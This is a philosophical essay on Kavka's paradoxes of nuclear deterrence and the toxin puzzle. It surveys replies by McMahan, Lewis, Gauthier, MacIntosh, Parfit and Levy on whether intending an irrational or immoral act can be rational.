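McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks it a mistake to focus on the intention. He imagines two countries, Sinceria and Incertia, each facing a hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders intend to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders think this intention is wrong, so they deliberately avoid deciding. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack, and the leaders might well fire under the pressure of an attack. Incertia is therefore more likely than Sinceria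 to use its weapons, even though only Sinceria's leaders have the forbidden intention. McMahan concludes that deterrence is wrong because it risks the use of the weapons. But he allows very bad consequences to outweigh this wrong, so his view doesn't settle whether N may form its intention.

He also doubts that a large country could rely on a bluff. A president might secretly resolve never to retaliate, but the officers below him would have to be willing to fire when ordered, or the enemy would find out. Dworkin replies that these officers intend only to obey orders. The difference is small, because an officer who intends to obey an order to destroy a city intends to destroy it if ordered.

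### From no way out to a narrower principle

Kavka ended the 1978 article by saying that he saw no entirely satisfactory way out of the paradoxes. He did think that the Wrongful Intentions Principle, considered by itself, should have an exception for cases like N's, but he found it harder to accept that virtue could prevent right action or that morality could require self-corruption. He thought all three paradoxes arose from a conflict between the principles we use to judge acts and those we use to judge people. A thoroughgoing utilitarian could accept his conclusions, and an extreme Kantian, who cares only about character and the will, could reject his assumption about usefulness, but Kavka thought both views too one-sided.

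By 1987 Kavka had reduced the problem of intentions to three claims that can't all be true: it would be wrong to retaliate; it is permissible to form the intention to retaliate; and if an act would be wrong under certain conditions, it is wrong to form the intention to do it under those conditions. He noticed that the U.S. Catholic bishops seemed to accept all three in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. Kavka restricted the third claim, the Wrongful Intentions Principle, so that it no longer covers deterrent intentions in Special Deterrent Situations, or more generally "problematic intentions," which are bad to carry out but good on the whole to have. He argued that our confidence in the principle comes from ordinary cases, and that the people who first held it had probably never considered a case like N's.

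With this restriction, Kavka denied only that forming the intention was wrong. He still thought that there was something wrong with the intention itself and with anyone who had it. So a good person still can't form it while remaining good, and may have to try to corrupt herself. The 1987 book reprints the 1978 article, including Kavka's admission that he saw no satisfactory way out.

Pustoszkin, in *Etyka nuklearnego odstraszania i racjonalność intencji warunkowych*, tries to preserve the principle by separating the intention to deter from the intention to retaliate. On her view, an intention has the same moral quality as the act it aims at, so the intention to deter is good and the intention to retaliate is bad. A leader can try to deter an attack by intending to form the intention to retaliate, while leaving open what he would do if attacked. This seems to avoid N's problem without solving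 it. In a Special Deterrent Situation, only a real intention to retaliate is likely to work, and intending to form one is not enough, just as it was not enough for the recipient of the toxin offer.

### Real nuclear deterrence

Actual nuclear deterrence fits the paradox only if it does more good than harm, a country needs it for defense, and it works only when the country really intends to retaliate immorally. Kavka was unsure whether the last condition holds. Nuclear retaliation would be so terrible that even a small chance of it may deter an attack. A government might therefore still deter an attack if it put off deciding whether to retaliate, or intended only limited strikes far from cities.

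Kavka doubted that these policies would be as reliable against a reckless future leader, and recalled how long the Western democracies took to respond to Hitler. He also doubted that an undecided government would always avoid the immoral intention. If a nation has the weapons, has plans for using them immorally and would probably follow those plans, he was inclined to say that it intends to use them immorally, even if its leaders haven't made up their minds. He concluded that we don't know whether the paradox applies. He thought that the Wrongful Intentions Principle, once restricted, couldn't be used to condemn deterrence whether or not the paradox applies, though deterrence might still be wrong for other reasons.

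The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfill. But he called the case of paradoxical nuclear deterrence "completely bogus." He compared it to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven other people's souls in exchange for yours. If you accepted, you would apparently be both a hero and a damned soul. Lewis thought a Christian should refuse to draw any conclusion from this, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation.

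According to Lewis, it is just as preposterous to suppose that a commander could know that only vengeance was left. After a large attack, he would not know how much of his country had survived, how many weapons the enemy still had or whether a counterattack might stop the war. Launching one might be right. An intention to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it was right would be frightening enough to deter any likely enemy. Leaders who intended anything worse would create a needless danger, so they would be wrong to form that intention. Lewis therefore sees no paradox in either case.

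The commander's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, because even if he doesn't know whether destroying a city would help, he can have conclusive reasons not to do it if he knows that it would kill a million people. Lewis grants that an all-out retaliatory strike could be nothing but vengeance, so to rule one out he has to rely on his claim that deterrence doesn't require it. His evidence is that a far smaller American arsenal had seemed enough to deter Stalin. But Kavka was worried about leaders more willing to take risks, and wanted a policy that would never fail even once. A few decades without a nuclear attack can't show that either a milder or a harsher threat would meet that standard.

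## From retaliation to the toxin: does a rational intention make the act rational?

Burge had commented on drafts of the 1978 article, but Kavka doesn't report what Burge said in the conversation that led to the toxin puzzle. The billionaire's offer keeps the part of nation N's problem that makes it puzzling and drops nearly everything else.

N intends to retaliate only if its rival attacks, while the recipient must intend to drink the toxin unconditionally. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. The toxin hurts only the person who drinks it, so drinking it isn't immoral and the only question is whether it would be rational. N also wants its intention to deter its rival, whereas the recipient isn't trying to deter anyone. In both cases, though, the intention is worth having for its autonomous effects but would be bad to carry out.

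The cases also differ in when the agent has to decide whether to act. Kavka called deterrent intentions self-stultifying, because one that works prevents the situation in which the agent would carry it out. N has to decide whether to retaliate only if its intention has failed to deter, whereas the recipient has to decide whether to drink after her intention has succeeded and the money is in her account. A country could maintain its intention for fifty years without ever facing that decision, but the recipient faces hers within a day. Gauthier came to think this difference matters a great deal.

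### Irrational retaliation and immoral retaliation

Drinking the toxin would be irrational but not immoral, so we can compare it only with a version of N's problem in which retaliating is irrational. That rules out the vengeful government in Kavka's 1987 book. Both intending to retaliate and retaliating would serve that government's ends, so it faces the moral paradox but no paradox about rationality.

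Kavka noticed that strategists worried that retaliating after a limited attack would be irrational, because it would invite another attack. They didn't seem to see a similar problem with retaliating after an all-out attack. Apparently they assumed that it is irrational to get one's own country destroyed but not to destroy someone else's.

To bring the two paradoxes back together, Kavka stipulates that the retaliator doesn't want revenge for its own sake and knows that the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis similarly supposes that the agent's ends are good, and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them ineffectively. Kavka thinks the two paradoxes should then have parallel solutions, which is why the toxin puzzle bears on nuclear retaliation.

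### Three claims that can't all be true

The paradox about rationality consists of three claims:

1. It would be irrational to retaliate after an attack, because retaliating would do harm without enough benefit to make up for it.
2. It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be irrational to do something under certain conditions, it is irrational to form the intention to do it under those conditions.

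In a 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier accepted that it can be rational to intend to retaliate and that it can't be rational to intend an irrational act. He concluded that retaliating must be rational too, even though he stipulated that it would do more harm than good by the retaliator's own standards.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the reasoning. Nobody can rationally intend something irrational, and rationality requires the agent to intend to retaliate, so retaliating must be rational. MacIntosh remarks that this sounds like arguing that something is true because it would be to one's advantage. Gauthier's fuller argument is that a rational agent first adopts whichever disposition she expects to serve her best, and an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was best to adopt.

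MacIntosh thinks this fails because of an objection by Mark Vorobej. Before an attack, the best disposition is to retaliate, but after the attack that disposition can only do harm, so the best one is not to retaliate. Even someone who judges acts by dispositions should therefore not retaliate, and if she can foresee this, she can't rationally intend to retaliate. The objection applies equally to the toxin. At midnight it is best to be disposed to drink, but by ten the next morning, with the money in the bank, it is best to be disposed not to.

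Kavka and Lewis give up the third claim instead. Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis answers that he can consistently approve of forming an intention today and reject retaliating tomorrow, because these are different acts. He grants that forming the intention, which should be done, might cause the retaliation, which shouldn't.

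In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit adds a point in Lewis's defense, which is that the policy requires only the intention. The acts are unwelcome side effects, which we can accept as part of a good policy without calling them rational. This is especially clear in the toxin case, because the billionaire pays just as much if the recipient pours the toxin away.

Dworkin agrees with Gauthier that someone who may legitimately make a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. But he thinks it is wrong to threaten civilians, so he uses the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion.

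Lewis raises a harder objection to his own view in a footnote. To implant an intention in yourself, you would have to implant a desire that would motivate you to fulfill it. Fulfilling the intention would then satisfy that desire, so it would be rational after all. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire wouldn't fit with the rest of what you want. If the recipient somehow gave herself a craving for the toxin, drinking it would satisfy the craving but serve nothing else she cares about.

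MacIntosh takes almost the opposite view of such desires. He thinks it is rational for our preferences to change when different ones would better serve those we have now. An agent who has come to prefer retaliating can rationally both intend to retaliate and do it. By the same reasoning, the recipient should come to prefer drinking the toxin, and she would then have no reason to change her mind in the afternoon. However, she has only until midnight to acquire this preference, and the terms of the offer don't allow her to use a hypnotist.

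### The toxin as a counterexample

Gauthier argued in 1984 that rational agents would be better off if retaliating were rational, because they could then deter attacks more effectively. Kavka replies by imagining another eccentric billionaire, who gives fortunes to all and only the people with some irrational trait. The trait would benefit anyone who had it, and other people could rationally try to acquire it, but the trait would still be irrational.

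Parfit makes a similar point using Gauthier's example of a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie, that belief would still be false. These examples show that an advantageous trait may be irrational and an advantageous belief may be false. They don't show that carrying out a useful intention is irrational, because Kavka's example starts with a trait that everyone already agrees is irrational.

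Kavka needs the toxin puzzle for that further step. N's deterrent intention is only one example of what Kavka calls problematic intentions, which are useful to have but bad to carry out. He argues that if Gauthier is right about deterrent intentions, he should be right about all problematic intentions, including the intention to drink the toxin. Suppose you form this intention and receive the million the next morning. Would it then be rational to drink the toxin? "Surely not," Kavka says, and he considers this argument conclusive.

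### Whether anyone could be in that position

Kavka asks us to suppose that you have formed the intention, but in 1983 he doubted that a rational person could. If a rational person can't, then no rational person ever faces the toxin with the million already in the bank. Gauthier could reply that anyone who reaches that position must have thought that drinking was rational.

Kavka had already answered a similar objection about deterrence, Gauthier's argument that rational agents couldn't form the intention to retaliate if retaliating were irrational. Kavka agreed that they can't form it while remaining fully rational, but replied that they can expose themselves to influences that make them irrational in the necessary way. He therefore accepted rational versions of his other two paradoxes. Sometimes it would be rational to form an intention that fully rational people can't form, if one could,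 and sometimes it is rational to try to make oneself less rational.

Gauthier complained that such an agent would be both rational and irrational. Kavka saw nothing incoherent in this, because she would be rational at one time and irrational at another. In an example Parfit adapts from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it is hard to believe that burning the manuscripts was rational too.

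The recipient in the 1983 story can't use this solution, because the contract rules out hypnosis, forgetting and outside incentives. Kavka leaves out these exclusions when he retells the story in 1987, so in that version she could hire the hypnotist and have the money by morning. If she became rational again before the afternoon, she would not drink the toxin. This version is coherent and shows that someone can profit from an intention that it would be foolish to carry out.

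The hypnotist case doesn't clearly refute Gauthier, because the agent's rational act was hiring the hypnotist. A reason to cause oneself to have an intention may not be a reason to intend, as the earlier discussion of Bratman suggested. According to Levy, Bratman also rejects the principle that a rational intention makes the act rational. Gauthier could accept that hiring the hypnotist was rational and still insist that an intention reached by deliberation is rational only if the act is.

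Kavka jokes that if Gauthier's theory is wrong but persuasive, someone who needed to become suitably irrational might do it by reading Gauthier. This suggests a better way to set up the counterexample. The 1983 contract forbids hypnosis, but it doesn't obviously forbid reading philosophy. Someone whom Gauthier had convinced could decide at midnight to drink, in the ordinary way, and win the million. If Kavka is right, her decision would be a mistake even though it was profitable, and she could still avoid a second mistake by not drinking the next afternoon.

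But she would have to find the arguments convincing, and Parfit points out that it isn't easy to acquire a belief when the only ground for it is that it would be useful. Kavka and Gauthier also disagree about whether she has made a mistake. The counterexample rests on the intuition that it would be pointless to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank. The intuition is strong, but not everyone shares it. Levy says the most popular approach to the puzzle among philosophers is arguably to hold that drinking would be rational.

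### Comparing whole courses of action

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends drinking the toxin with a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's the week after, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbor will help first only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbor. If he judges each act by its consequences, he knows that he won't return the help, so he can't sincerely assure his neighbor that he will, and he harvests alone.

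Gauthier thinks the farmer should compare whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and keeping it is better than harvesting alone. Giving it sincerely and then breaking it would be better still. This can happen, but nobody can plan it, because sincerely assuring someone involves intending to do what one says. Levy reports that Gauthier says the same about the toxin in his 1998 papers. A person may intend to drink and later change her mind, but she can't adopt that as a course of action.

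When the time comes to act, Gauthier's agent compares how her life will go if she sticks to her commitment with how it would have gone if she had never made it. If sticking to it is at least as good, she should stick to it. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and she should do whatever is best now. Someone who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise. Someone who offers $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50 should still pay $100, provided the object is worth that much to her. On the earlier figures, the recipient gets 90 by drinking and would have had 0 without the intention. She should therefore drink, even though she could now have 100 by not drinking.

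Gauthier also imagines that the recipient could convince the donor by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. He argues that this would be worth enduring for a million dollars, so surely it is rational just to make up her mind to drink and avoid the miserable night. The example shows that making up her mind would be less unpleasant, if she could do it. But someone tied to a couch has no choice in the morning, so the example doesn't show that drinking would be rational when she is free not to.

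### Why the later view separates the two cases

Gauthier's test gives a different answer about retaliation. Suppose that the farmer and his neighbor maintain a lane together, and the neighbor proposes to stop. The farmer threatens to stop too, although he would rather maintain the lane alone than have no lane. If the neighbor stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer worse off than if he had never made it. So he shouldn't carry it out, and if he knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier acknowledges that this undercuts his 1984 defense of deterrence. The answers differ because the recipient drinks the toxin after her intention has earned her the money, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only after it has failed.

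Gauthier does allow that a firm with a policy of always retaliating against price cutters may rationally take a loss in one case because the policy has been profitable overall. But a rational agent can't sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on her if she had to carry it out, because no policy could bring enough benefits to make up for it. If N cared enough about the harm retaliation would do, its threat would presumably be of this kind. By 1994, Gauthier agreed with Kavka that a fully rational agent might be unable to form the intention she needs to deter an attack, but he still disagreed about the toxin.

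This concession also weakens his case about the toxin. His main complaint against Kavka was that, on Kavka's account, rational agents would have to get around their own rationality to get what they want. But his own rational agent may now be unable to make a threat that would save her.

People also can't sincerely give some assurances that would benefit them. In one of Gauthier's examples, helping each other is worth 8 to one person with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while going without help is worth 5. He can expect 6.4 from giving an assurance and keeping it. But if he is unlucky, he will do better to break it, so the only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. The other person would get 10 if he helped and nothing if he didn't, so she can expect 8 from this conditional promise. She turns it down because she can get 9 without cooperating.

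The recipient would have a similar problem if the scanner sometimes made mistakes. If she formed the intention and the money didn't arrive, drinking would leave her at −10, when she could have had 0 by never forming the intention. Under Gauthier's test, she shouldn't drink in that case. She could therefore form only a conditional intention, to drink if the money arrived, but the billionaire is paying for an unconditional one.

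### Whether a good plan can include an irrational act

Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is better than never having the intention, but he denies that this makes drinking rational. Gauthier calls the whole course of action rational because it has a better outcome than the alternative course. By the same standard, we should compare drinking with not drinking, and drinking is worse by a day's illness. Gauthier would need some reason to judge plans by their outcomes but acts by the plans they belong to, and Levy finds none. People who stick to good plans may do better in the long run, but some of the steps could still be irrational.

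Gauthier offers a reason, though it may not be good enough. He thinks we should judge ways of deliberating by all their effects, including the commitments they make possible, and then judge acts by the ways of deliberating that recommend them. Someone who deliberates as he proposes can win the million, unlike someone who deliberates as Levy proposes. But this is another argument from advantage to rationality, the kind Kavka's second billionaire was meant to answer. In a 1998 passage that Levy quotes, Gauthier himself wrote that the benefits of believing one has a reason to drink seem irrelevant to whether the belief is true.

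Parfit raises a different objection, against Gauthier's earlier theory about dispositions. His paper, finished in 1994, doesn't discuss Gauthier's later work. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore all threats, which is reasonable because the other person can tell what his dispositions are. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for Parfit to ignore this threat and die.

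Gauthier later required that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit therefore adds to his example that ignoring threats once saved the agent's life. The disposition has then done the agent more good than harm, so by this requirement he should still refuse to give up the coconut, even if rescuers have just landed on the beach. This is very hard to accept. Gauthier's 1994 test seems to have the same result, because it too compares keeping a commitment with never having made it.

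Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still beneficial. Parfit could then rationally hand over the coconut. But people could also rationally break their promises as soon as they had received the benefits, and Gauthier wanted to show that keeping them is rational. The recipient would have no reason to drink either, because her intention is no longer useful once she has the money. So Gauthier's argument for drinking the toxin works only if past benefits count, and in that case it is also rational to die rather than give up a coconut.

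He might distinguish the cases by saying that the recipient has made a commitment, while the man on the island has only a disposition. Parfit grants that the idea of commitment has some appeal when someone has gained from being trustworthy. But the recipient hasn't promised anyone that she will drink the toxin, and the billionaire told her from the start that she didn't have to.
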